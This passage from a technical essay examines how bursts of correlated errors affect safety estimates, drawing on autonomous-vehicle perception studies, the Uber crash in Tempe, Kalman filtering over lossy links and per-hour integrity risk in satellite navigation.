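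The failure of the model without confidence intervals is harder to interpret. Persistence could explain it, but so could sampling error or the difference in speed between the two sets of drives. With small bins, adding confidence intervals alone corrected the failure, which suggests that the discrepancy there was modest.

### How much 181,000 frames are worth

Coppola and Espinosa note in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that a binomial confidence interval is designed for independent trials. The 181,000 records came from 500 drives, with 362 frames per drive. That is about one frame every 0.6 metres, so neighbouring frames show almost the same picture.

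Correlation reduces the information in such a sample. Let each of m frames in a drive have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two of them, after allowing for distance. The variance of their sum has m terms equal to σ² and m(m − 1) terms equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the frames were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². The effective sample size is therefore the nominal size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 362 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 37.1, so 181,000 records carry as much information about the overall detection rate as 4,900 independent ones. Recording twice as many frames per drive would add only about 60 to the effective sample size if ρ stayed at 0.1, because that size can never exceed the number of drives divided by ρ, here 5,000.

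The method uses bins, and the loss within a single bin is smaller. A car at 6 m/s spends about 8.6 frames in a five-metre bin, so each bin contains some 4,300 records. At ρ = 0.1 these are equivalent to about 2,400 independent records. But frames this close together may be far more strongly correlated. At ρ = 0.9 they are equivalent to about 550 independent records, and if all the frames from each drive agree, they are equivalent to 500, one for each drive.

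In that last case, the published recipe would give intervals that are much too narrow. For a detection rate of 50%, 42 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, it gives about ±2.5 percentage points when it should give ±7.2. Such an interval would contain the true rate about 73% of the time instead of 99.9%.

The widening step can hide this problem. For the artificial detector, it adds 12 points at each end of the bin around 35 metres, more than enough to cover the missing 4.7 points. But it adds only about two points near the obstacle, where detection is almost certain and the curve is nearly flat. The amount it adds depends on how quickly the detection rate changes with distance, not on how strongly the frames are correlated.

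The formula also applies to the choice of obstacle. An estimate of how often the detector finds stopped cars in general would group the frames by type of car, and the study used only one type. If two frames of the same type of car have a correlation of 0.1, the 181,000 frames give about as much information as ten independent ones.

### Resampling whole drives

Engineers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole drives. They draw 500 drives at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the frames from each drive drawn. From this sample they recalculate the detection rate in every bin and the probability of a safe run, and they repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms an approximate confidence interval. A long burst of misses within a drive is included or left out as a whole, so the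 spread of the results reflects the correlation between frames in the same drive.

This procedure, a bootstrap over drives, lacks the exact guarantee of a Clopper–Pearson interval. If the detector missed nothing in a bin, every resample will contain no misses and the interval will have zero width. Picking one random frame per drive in each bin is simpler. This leaves 500 independent records, for which the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid. With no misses among them, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.6%.

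Both remedies require the drives themselves to be independent, and they repair only the error bars, not the fresh draw at every step.

### From 6 m/s to 20 m/s

The 500 constant-speed drives recorded the frames in order, so they could also show how long the bursts last. But the braking car starts at more than three times the speed of those drives, and how a burst changes with speed depends on what causes it.

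If the detector fails along a six-metre stretch of road where the background hides the Prius's outline, then at ten frames a second the car spends ten frames there at 6 m/s but only three at 20 m/s. Burst lengths measured in the slow drives would be too long for the fast ones. If a light dazzles the camera for one second, the burst lasts ten frames at either speed, but the faster car covers 20 metres instead of six. If the detector cannot recognize the vehicle at all, the burst lasts for the whole run at either speed.

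The detection rate at each distance could be the same at 6 m/s and 20 m/s even if the bursts of misses differ, so matching rates would not show that data from one speed apply at the other. Speed matters more when the model includes the last three outcomes, because the chance of a miss after three misses would be estimated from images 0.6 metres apart but applied to images up to two metres apart.

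Braking also changes the length of the bursts. A car that detects the obstacle slows down, so it spends longer in any bad stretch of road than a car that misses the obstacle and keeps its speed. Constant-speed drives don't include this effect. To measure burst lengths with it included, engineers would have to record every frame of the braking drives too.

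## Simulated drives with equal error rates and different error durations

In a simulator, engineers can set the miss rate and how long each burst of misses lasts separately, which they cannot do on the road. Piazzoni and colleagues did this in 2020 with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When Apollo followed another car, the length of the bursts mattered much more than the miss rate. When it had to predict the path of a crossing pedestrian, frequent brief errors were dangerous too.

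### An error generator in place of the camera

Piazzoni and colleagues bypassed the part of Apollo 3.5 that turns sensor signals into a list of objects. Instead, they took the true list of objects and their positions from their simulator, LGSVL, added errors to it and passed the result to the planner, the part that determines how the car drives. This takes much less computation than generating realistic camera images and laser scans, and it gives full control over the errors.

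In the first three test cases, Apollo approaches a car on a straight road and follows it to a red traffic light. The car ahead averages 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The only errors are misses, timed by a two-state chain like the one in the braking loop. Piazzoni and colleagues varied the long-run share of time in which Apollo detects the car, from 0 to 100%, and the average time before the chain changes state, up to ten seconds. They ran each combination at least 30 times and counted runs without a collision as successes.

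### Following another car

The success rate rose with the share of frames in which Apollo detected the car, but only up to about 75%, and then stayed level. The duration of the undetected intervals had a much larger effect. Even at a low detection rate, Apollo could avoid a collision if the intervals were short enough.

This fits the braking loop, where longer bursts raised the risk steeply as long as they were shorter than the tolerance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision becomes unavoidable after two seconds without a detection. With a miss rate of p and a mean burst of T seconds, the number of dangerous bursts per second is

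(p/T)·e^(−2/T).

At a miss rate of 25%, a dangerous burst of misses occurs about every five hours if bursts average 0.2 seconds, and every 30 seconds if they average one second. Halving the miss rate only halves the frequency of dangerous bursts in either case, because that frequency is proportional to the miss rate p, while the average burst duration T appears in an exponent.

After 30 runs without a collision, the true collision probability could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. This experiment could not detect an improvement from one collision in a thousand runs to one in a million, so the plateau does not mean that detecting a car in 75% of frames is good enough.

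The published graphs also don't fully separate the effects of error duration and frequency, although the design allowed it. They plot success against the longest undetected interval in a run rather than the mean duration set in the chain. A higher miss rate means more bursts, which makes a very long one more likely, so some of the effect attributed to duration may come from frequency. Grouping the runs by miss rate and comparing durations within each group would separate the two.

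### A drone that flies on old positions

In *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) used a drone-control simulator to compare persistent misses with independent ones. The Markov model, which represents persistent misses, gave a better estimate of how well the drone was controlled. Their explanation is that a miss in one frame makes misses in the following frames likely, which in effect reduces the controller's sampling rate.

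At a fixed miss rate, the average number of measurements per second does not change, but the latest measurement is older on average. It is at least j frames old if the last j frames were all misses, which in a two-state chain has probability p·(1 − r)^(j−1). Adding this up over all j from 1 gives a mean age of

p/r = p·L frames.

With a miss rate of 20%, the mean age of the last known position is 0.25 frames if misses are independent and two frames if the average burst lasts ten. Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s, runs ten frames a second and uses the last known position until it gets a new one. The position it uses lags by an average of 12.5 centimetres with independent misses and one metre with bursts. For a controller like this, assuming independence underestimates this lag when misses come in bursts.

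### Error models fitted to recorded drives

The 2020 study used chains with hand-picked settings. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated the settings from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They then compared the software's output with the positions that human annotators had marked.

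The resulting model has a separate two-state chain for each combination of zone and visibility. The zones divide the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and ten-metre rings, and visibility has four levels, based on how much of the object can be seen. Some combinations have little or no data, so a statistical smoothing method fills them in from neighbouring zones. The model also draws an error in distance and direction for each detected object.

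The annotations are half a second apart, so each step of a fitted chain represents half a second. Anyone who runs such a chain at a different frame rate has to convert it. Suppose that the miss rate is 20% and the recovery probability is 0.2 per half-second, which gives a mean burst of 2.5 seconds. At ten frames a second, the unconverted chain would give bursts of only half a second, with exactly the same miss rate. The correct conversion uses the factor λ = 1 − a − r, by which the correlation between misses shrinks at each step. Here λ is 0.75 per half-second. Its fifth root, 0.944, is the factor per tenth of a second, and the new recovery probability is

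(1 − p)·(1 − 0.944) = 0.045.

The mean burst is then about 22 frames, or 2.2 seconds. It is slightly shorter than 2.5 seconds because the finer chain includes brief recoveries between annotations.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three versions of the model: one for a camera alone, one for a laser scanner alone, and one for both combined with radar. They tested each version with Apollo 5.0 in three scenarios, 500 times per scenario. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a pedestrian crossing the road in 99.2% of runs, and within a metre of a slower car ahead in 61.6%. With the other two sensor setups, it never came that close to either.

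Yet the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. Its large position error kept Apollo from recognizing that the paths would cross. The detection rate did not reflect this error because the analysis counted any detection within ten metres of the object as correct. The experiment shows that detectors with similar detection rates can produce opposite outcomes, but it does not isolate the effect of duration.

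Assuming independent errors may also have made the camera look worse than it is. For a given zone and visibility, the model draws a new position error in each frame, but a camera that places a pedestrian two metres too far away will probably make nearly the same error in the next frame. A constant error leaves the estimated speed correct, while errors that change at random in every frame make the pedestrian appear to jump back and forth. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the 2020 study, random position noise of up to 12% of the distance made little difference to how much room Apollo left a crossing pedestrian.

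### A pedestrian whose track keeps breaking

In another test in the 2020 study, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, and Apollo received the pedestrian's correct position in every frame. But in each frame, Apollo had some probability of losing the track, which is the link between the current detection and earlier ones. It could then treat the pedestrian as a new obstacle.

The car drove less safely as the probability of losing the track increased. Near 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would walk into its path and did not brake. By contrast, when following another car, Apollo had handled frequent interruptions more easily than rare ones.

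Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry. A car ahead is already in the vehicle's path, so a single detection is enough reason to brake. When a pedestrian is still at the kerb, the software needs several linked detections to work out where the pedestrian is going.

Piazzoni and colleagues increased the number of track losses but did not compare different arrangements of the same number of losses, so their test does not by itself prove that scattered errors are worse than clustered ones.

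### The crash in Tempe

The test was designed to reproduce a real failure. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had detected.

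The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, so a count of missed frames would have shown almost nothing wrong. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
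| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. The software gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. After most of the changes in the table, it therefore predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a classification lasted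 a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, but still not that she would cross in front of the car.

Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a stop from 72 km/h takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the woman. At that point, the last recorded prediction was still that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

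The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticizes Uber's safety culture. It names three reasons for the software's wrong predictions: the system did not identify the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions when it reclassified her, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

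Because these causes acted together, the crash is not clear evidence that a lasting error would have been safer. If the software had classified her as an unknown object throughout, it would always have predicted that she would stay still. If it had kept the label "vehicle", a longer history might have revealed her sideways movement, but the software would still have assumed that her goal was to follow the lane, making it less likely to predict that movement.

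Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. The company also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, which braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But that version included other improvements and classified the woman correctly, so the replay does not establish how much of the earlier braking came from keeping her previous positions.

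### When a loop needs an unbroken history

A simple calculation can separate the arrangement of errors from their number. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's speed by fitting a straight line to m successive positions. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ and the frames are Δt seconds apart, the standard deviation of the estimated speed is

(σ/Δt)·√(12/(m·(m² − 1))).

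If position errors are independent between frames, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 metres, a straight-line fit at ten frames a second estimates velocity with a standard error of 2.8 m/s after two frames, 0.63 m/s after five and 0.22 m/s after ten. A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 m/s, so two frames are too few to estimate walking speed and ten are enough.

Now suppose that the software needs ten unbroken frames, that any bad frame erases the history, and that it has 30 frames, or three seconds, in which to react. A bad frame can be a miss, a lost track or a changed classification. One frame in five is bad. The table compares this software with a loop that needs no history but fails after ten bad frames in a row:

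| Cause of failure within 30 frames | Independent errors | Bursts averaging ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bad frames in a row | 0.000002 | 0.23 |
| No ten good frames in a row | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Persistent errors make failure more than 100,000 times as likely in the loop that fails after ten bad frames in a row, but a fifth as likely in the loop that needs history. The second loop resembles the car without a tracker, because a single error is enough to spoil a stretch of ten frames.

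How long the software has to wait for its ten frames shows why safety can collapse as track losses become frequent. Let q be the probability of a bad frame, with errors independent, and let W_m be the average number of frames until m good ones have occurred in a row. To get there, the software first needs m − 1 good frames in a row and then one more. With probability q that last frame is bad and it has to start again:

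W_m = W_(m−1) + 1 + q·W_m, so W_m = (W_(m−1) + 1)/(1 − q).

Starting from W₀ = 0, this gives an average wait of 13 frames at q = 5%, 42 at 20% and 2,046 at 50% to get ten good frames in a row. At ten frames a second, these waits last 1.3 seconds, 4.2 seconds and almost three and a half minutes. Apollo may need fewer than ten frames, particularly when it receives exact positions, but the wait grows steeply for any m above two or three.

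Scattered errors cause more failures than long-lasting errors only if they are frequent. With independent errors at a rate of 2%, only 0.16% of three-second runs fail to produce ten good frames in a row. If the same 2% came from errors that last for a whole run, 2% of runs would fail. Assuming independence would then underestimate the failure rate by a factor of twelve, even for a loop that needs an unbroken history.

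Uber's software change removes much of this sensitivity, because a brief error no longer erases what came before it. The nine-frame tracker in the stopped-car case does the same for missed detections. The effect of scattered errors therefore depends as much on the software that links the frames as on the detector.

### Closed-loop tests since 2024

The two Apollo studies used versions 3.5 and 5.0 of a single driving system, both now old. A threshold such as 75% detection depends on how that system tracks objects and brakes, so it may not hold for others. Piazzoni and colleagues recognized in 2023 that properly validating a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests, but they only checked that its errors resembled the real ones in size and distribution. Their model also leaves out phantom objects.

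Newer error models are more realistic in other respects. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a neural network that imitates the errors of a particular detector, including some that depend on the rest of the scene, such as reporting the same object twice. It reproduces the detector's precision and average position and velocity errors better than simpler models do, but these metrics do not test whether its bursts of errors match the detector's in length.

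*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead disappeared from the software's view for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. A detection gap can therefore remain dangerous after it ends if the software has lost the car's history. Deliberate interference caused the gaps, so 27.3% is not an estimate of the collision rate in ordinary driving. The study also compares these runs with normal perception, not with runs that have the same number of missed frames in shorter gaps.

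*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) examines cars that combine their own sensor data with data from other vehicles or roadside equipment. It notes that a series of perception errors often occurs shortly before an accident. Its statistical analysis finds that driving violations become more likely as the number of errors increases, but a count of errors cannot show whether duration has a separate effect.

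In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) take duration into account, but on recorded drives, where the detector's errors can't change the car's path. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid it. For a phantom object that persists, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. They score each frame and then combine the scores for each tracked object. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fall below their thresholds for a critical error. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding important failures in large datasets, not as a replacement for closed-loop tests.

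## A control system that loses its measurements

When the drone flew on old positions, its error was roughly proportional to the age of its last measurement. In an unstable system, such as a pendulum balanced upright, an error in the estimated state grows by a constant factor at every step, so one long gap does far more harm than several short ones. Control engineers have proved how many lost measurements such a system can tolerate. When losses come in bursts, the limit for the simplest systems depends on how quickly the link recovers, not on how often it fails.

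### How the error grows and shrinks

Suppose a single number describes the system. Each step multiplies this number by a factor a > 1 and adds a random disturbance with variance Q. (From here on, a is this growth factor, not the probability that a working detector starts to fail.) A sensor measures the number with a random error of variance R and sends the result over a link that may lose it.

A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of such a system, first predicts the next state. When a measurement arrives, the filter corrects the prediction, giving more weight to whichever of the two is more certain. It also calculates P, the variance of its prediction error. If no measurement arrives, there is no correction, and

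new P = a²P + Q.

The factor is a² because variance is an average of squared errors. If a measurement does arrive, the correction first reduces P to PR/(P + R), so

new P = a²·PR/(P + R) + Q.

The fraction PR/(P + R) is always smaller than R, so receiving a single measurement brings the variance down to at most a²R + Q, however large it was.

Let a = 1.5, and let the disturbance and the sensor error each have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If every measurement arrives, the prediction error settles at a standard deviation of 1.6 cm. Five losses in a row raise it to 14 cm, and the next arrival brings it back to 1.8 cm. (The filter assumes that errors in the measurements that do arrive are independent, which is a separate problem that satellite navigation illustrates.)

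### Two conditions for a bounded average

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked when the expected variance, the average of P over all possible patterns of loss, stays bounded as time goes on. For a single-number system with independent losses at rate p, it does so if and only if

a²p < 1.

If measurements are lost independently with probability p, the last j are all missing with probability p^j, and by then the variance has grown by a factor of about a^(2j). Gaps of length j therefore contribute about (a²p)^j to the average, which is finite only if a²p is below 1. For a = 1.5, p must be below 1/2.25, or about 44%.

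Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledged that losses in a real sensor network would be correlated. Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, therefore used the two-state chain from the braking loop. A burst that has lasted exactly j steps so far has probability p·r·(1 − r)^(j−1), so its contribution to the average is about

p·r·a²·[a²(1 − r)]^(j−1).

The sum is finite if and only if

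a²(1 − r) < 1.

The average loss rate no longer appears in the condition. It only multiplies every term, so reducing it makes each term smaller but cannot make a divergent sum finite. For independent losses, where r = 1 − p, the two conditions are the same.

For a = 1.5, the recovery probability must be above 0.556, so the mean burst length must be below 1.8 steps. If a link loses 5% of measurements in bursts averaging ten steps, a²(1 − r) is 2.025 and the expected variance grows without limit. The same happens if the link loses one measurement in a million in bursts of the same average length. Yet the expected variance stays bounded if a link loses 60% of measurements but recovers from each loss with probability 0.6.

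Nielsen and colleagues' LTE and Wi-Fi links lost packets about equally often, but this system's expected variance would be unbounded over LTE (r = 0.26) and bounded over Wi-Fi (r = 0.95).

Huang and Dey proved their condition for the peak variance, the value of P at the end of each burst. For the variance at every step, their proof covered only independent losses and links that are as likely to fail as to recover, and so lose half of all measurements. *Mean square stability for Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses* (You, Fu and Xie, 2011) removed this restriction.

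The limit of 1.8 steps holds only for a two-state chain. If 99% of bursts end at each step with probability 0.9 and the other 1% with probability 0.1, the mean length is 1.2 steps, well below the limit, but the rare long bursts alone make the expected variance unbounded. If a few bursts never end, as with a vehicle that the detector will never recognize, the expected variance is unbounded for any growth factor above 1.

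### Systems with several dimensions

Most real systems need several numbers to describe their state, such as a position and a speed. For these systems, a is the largest growth factor (the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues of the system's matrix). Sinopoli and colleagues proved that a²p < 1 is still necessary under independent losses, and that it is also sufficient if one measurement determines the whole state, apart from noise, or if only one growth factor is above 1. For other systems, they gave upper and lower bounds on the tolerable loss rate. Mo and Sinopoli then calculated the exact rate for a much wider class of systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

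You and colleagues obtained similar results for bursts. The condition a²(1 − r) < 1 is always necessary, and for many systems it is sufficient, but they also give an example in which the loss rate matters again. One quantity is multiplied by 1.5 at each step and another by −1.5, and the sensor measures only their sum. After two steps both have been multiplied by 2.25, so a second measurement gives the same sum on a larger scale and does not help to separate them. The filter needs two measurements an odd number of steps apart. In terms of p and r, the exact condition is

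(1 − r)² + p·r²/(1 − p) < 1/a⁴.

At r = 0.6, the simpler condition holds at any loss rate, but this one requires a loss rate below 9.4%. If losses are independent, the limit is 20% under this condition, compared with 44% under the simpler one.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, proved that every system has such a boundary. For each recovery probability that meets the necessary condition, the channel's probability of starting to fail has a critical value above which the expected variance can become unbounded. They give a test for any linear system that guarantees stability if passed, but no general explicit formula for the exact boundary.

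The condition is stricter for more unstable systems. Epstein, Shi and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic performance of state estimation across a lossy network*, simulated a two-link pendulum in steps of about five milliseconds. Their matrix implies that the pendulum's fastest-growing error increases by about 6% per step, so the mean burst must be shorter than about nine steps, or 45 milliseconds. In an example from You and colleagues, a filter tracks a target's position, speed and acceleration. Its errors grow during a gap, but not exponentially, so any recovery probability above zero keeps the expected variance bounded. Such a tracker in a car can still lose an object during a long burst, but it does not have the instability described here.

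### An average dominated by very rare runs

The average variance can be unbounded because of events that almost never happen, so an unbounded average does not imply certain failure. Epstein and colleagues illustrate this with a = 2 and an independent 26% chance of losing each measurement, just above the limit of 25%. The probability of losing all of the first k measurements is 0.26^k, and when this happens the variance grows by a factor of at least 4^k. This event therefore contributes at least 1.04^k times the initial variance to the average. As k increases, the probability of the event falls towards zero while its contribution grows without limit.

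Bursts make this effect extreme. In the example with a = 1.5, a 5% loss rate and bursts averaging ten steps, about one in every 3,500 runs of 50 steps loses every measurement. Those runs alone raise the root-mean-square error over all runs to 200 kilometres, although the system normally predicts to within a couple of centimetres. A real system would have failed long before its error became that large, and the size of the error after failure does not matter.

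The threshold also depends on which average the engineer chooses. In *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, Censi (2009) showed that under independent losses the average absolute error is bounded if and only if a·p < 1. For a = 1.5 this allows losses of up to 67%, not 44%. Censi therefore questions whether the system really behaves differently on the two sides of the usual threshold. Huang and Dey found that bounding the average of P², which gives even more weight to large errors, requires a⁴(1 − r) < 1, so the mean burst length must be below about 1.25 steps instead of 1.8.

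Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system whose threshold is an arrival rate of 36%, and found that a small increase in the rate reduced the error about a thousandfold. They report that the rate rose from 30% to 40%, which would cross the threshold and seem to contradict Censi, but the labels on their plots give rates of 10% and 15%. The errors shown fit the labels much better. At an arrival rate of 30%, an error as large as the one plotted would need about 50 losses in a row, and the chance of such a run in the 500 steps shown is only a few in a million. If the labels are correct, the error fell a thousandfold while the arrival rate stayed below the threshold.

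Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that under independent losses the variance settles into a fixed long-run distribution for any arrival rate above zero, even if that distribution has an infinite mean. They also point out that even when the mean is finite, the estimate can be too poor to use for long periods.

### From an error limit to a tolerance

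For safety, the useful question is how likely the error is to cross a fixed limit. Starting from a variance P₀, the variance after k losses in a row is

a^(2k)·P₀ + Q·(a^(2k) − 1)/(a² − 1).

The tolerance k is the smallest number of losses that takes this above the limit. The braking loop's tolerance of ten was an assumption, but here k follows from the growth factor, the noise and the limit.

The starting variance can slightly change how many losses the system tolerates. In an example by Epstein and colleagues with a = 1.3, the variance at the start of a burst is between 1.52 and 2.19, and the limit is 6.25. Two losses push the variance past the limit if it starts above 1.72, and otherwise it takes three. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, removed this uncertainty by having the sensor run its own filter and send the resulting estimate. Every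 arrival then restores the same variance, so the number of tolerable losses is fixed.

In systems with several dimensions, one measurement may not be enough to reset the error. Epstein and colleagues solve this by including several earlier measurements in each message. This works when the link loses a good measurement, but not when a camera fails to detect an object, because then there is no measurement to resend.

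For the system with a = 1.5, suppose the limit is a standard deviation of one metre, at which the error exceeds one metre about a third of the time. Nine losses in a row raise the standard deviation to at most 77 cm and ten to at least 107 cm, so the tolerance is ten. Over 50 steps, with 5% of measurements lost in bursts averaging ten, the probability of reaching the limit is 9.5%, the same as for the car with a tracker.

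Because the error grows exponentially, raising the limit from one metre to ten increases the burst of lost measurements the system can tolerate only from ten steps to sixteen. If each measurement is lost independently with probability 5%, those six extra steps make fatal bursts 64 million times rarer. If losses instead come in bursts that average ten steps, the extra steps prevent only about half of the fatal ones. An engineer who assumes independence would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of the looser limit.

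Whether the expected variance is bounded says little about the probability of failure. This table gives the probability of reaching the one-metre limit within an hour, at ten steps a second:

| Losses | Expected variance | Probability of reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% | Bounded | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent, 40% | Bounded | 0.90 |
| Bursts averaging ten steps, 5% | Unbounded | Almost 1 |
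| Bursts averaging ten steps, one loss in a million steps | Unbounded | 0.0014 |

In the second row, the expected variance is at most 24 cm², and the limit is 10,000 cm². By Markov's inequality, the probability of exceeding the limit at any given step is at most 24/10,000, or 0.24%. The true probability is 0.01%, but an hour has 36,000 steps, and a single fatal burst among them is enough to cause failure. In the last row, a burst that reaches the limit may then produce an enormous error, which makes the expected variance infinite, but such a burst begins only about once a month.

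## Satellite navigation: from risk per sample to risk per hour

Regulators limit the risk of satellite navigation per hour of flight or per approach to a runway, but an aircraft's receiver calculates a new position, with its own risk, about once a second. To convert one into the other, engineers have to decide how many independent chances of failure an hour contains. Treating every second as independent makes this number too high, which overstates the hourly risk. But if the receiver averages successive measurements, the same assumption makes each position look more accurate than it is, which understates the risk.

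### The requirement

A receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites. A faulty satellite clock can make that position badly wrong, which is most dangerous when the pilot gets no warning. According to *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization defines integrity risk as the probability that the position error exceeds an alert limit during a given period without a timely warning. Engineers call such an event hazardously misleading information.

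*Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for horizontal guidance. For approaches that also use satellites for vertical guidance, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint US and European group, lists 10⁻⁷ per approach, with alert limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. An approach is taken to last 150 seconds, and the warning must come within six seconds.

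Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses surplus satellites to check the position. If the position changes too much when the receiver leaves a satellite out, that satellite may be faulty. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) extends this to several constellations, such as GPS and Galileo, and to two radio frequencies. With each position, the receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small probability. The aircraft can't use the system for an operation if the protection level is larger than that operation's alert limit.

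The protection level applies to a single moment, so calculating it requires a risk limit per sample. If an hour contains 3,600 independent samples, the hourly limit of 10⁻⁷ allows each sample a risk of 10⁻⁷/3,600, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. If the error stays the same all hour, each sample may have the full 10⁻⁷.

### Failures that come in clusters

An error that lasts for minutes produces a cluster of bad samples, but a single bad sample is enough to endanger the aircraft. Multiplying the risk per sample by 3,600 to get the risk per hour counts every sample in the cluster as a separate failure.

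The statistician Ross Leadbetter published the general theory in 1983. Let F(u) be the probability that one sample is below a limit u. The probability that n independent samples are all below it is F(u)ⁿ. If samples close together depend on each other but distant ones are nearly independent, then for a high limit and a long series the probability is approximately

F(u)^(θn),

where θ, the extremal index, is a number between 0 and 1. In most cases it is the inverse of the mean cluster size, the average number of samples above the limit in each cluster. The effective number of independent samples is θn.

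With clusters of 20, θ is 0.05, and the 3,600 samples in an hour count as 180:

| | Independent samples | Clusters of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per hour if the risk per sample is 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Risk per hour if the risk per sample is 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Risk allowed per sample for 10⁻⁷ per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A short period needs a correction because it may begin in the middle of a cluster. The effective number of independent samples is then about 1 + (n − 1)θ. For the car without a tracker, bursts average ten frames, so θ is 0.1 and the effective number is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Its 50 frames therefore carried about as much risk as six independent ones.

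Satellite faults follow the same rule. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, give the probability that a fault affects some part of a period T as

p·(1 + T/D),

where p is the probability that the fault is present at a given moment and D is its mean duration. If p is 10⁻⁵ and D is one hour, the probability for an hour of flight is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying p by 3,600 would give 3.6%, which is 1,800 times too high.

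### How many samples an approach contains

Aviation standards have long allowed for correlation, but only roughly. *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* (Mimouni, Maliet and Antic, 2023) describes the standard for receivers that use corrections broadcast by satellite. That standard treats errors as identical for 360 seconds and independent after that, so an hour contains ten samples and an approach contains one. The 360 seconds reflects the time scale of ionospheric corrections, and according to the standard, the model is somewhat arbitrary. The 2019 algorithm for ARAIM also relied on correlation without calculating its effect. For example, it applied a limit on unexpected interruptions, originally set for 15 seconds, to a whole 150-second approach.

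Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM*, replaced this with a "number of effective samples", which they estimated and bounded. The bound, as Blanch and colleagues set it out in 2022, uses the time allowed for a warning. An error counts as a failure only if it stays above the limit, without an alert, for that whole time. If checkpoints are spaced that far apart, every failure must include at least one of them, so the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at the checkpoints. There are 150/6 = 25 checkpoints in an approach and 360 to 450 in an hour. Like the bound np, this sum is valid however the errors depend on each other.

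The time allowed for a warning is a tolerance, like the ten frames in the braking loop, so treating the samples within it as independent would greatly underestimate the risk. The checkpoint method avoids this by counting a single bad checkpoint as a failure.

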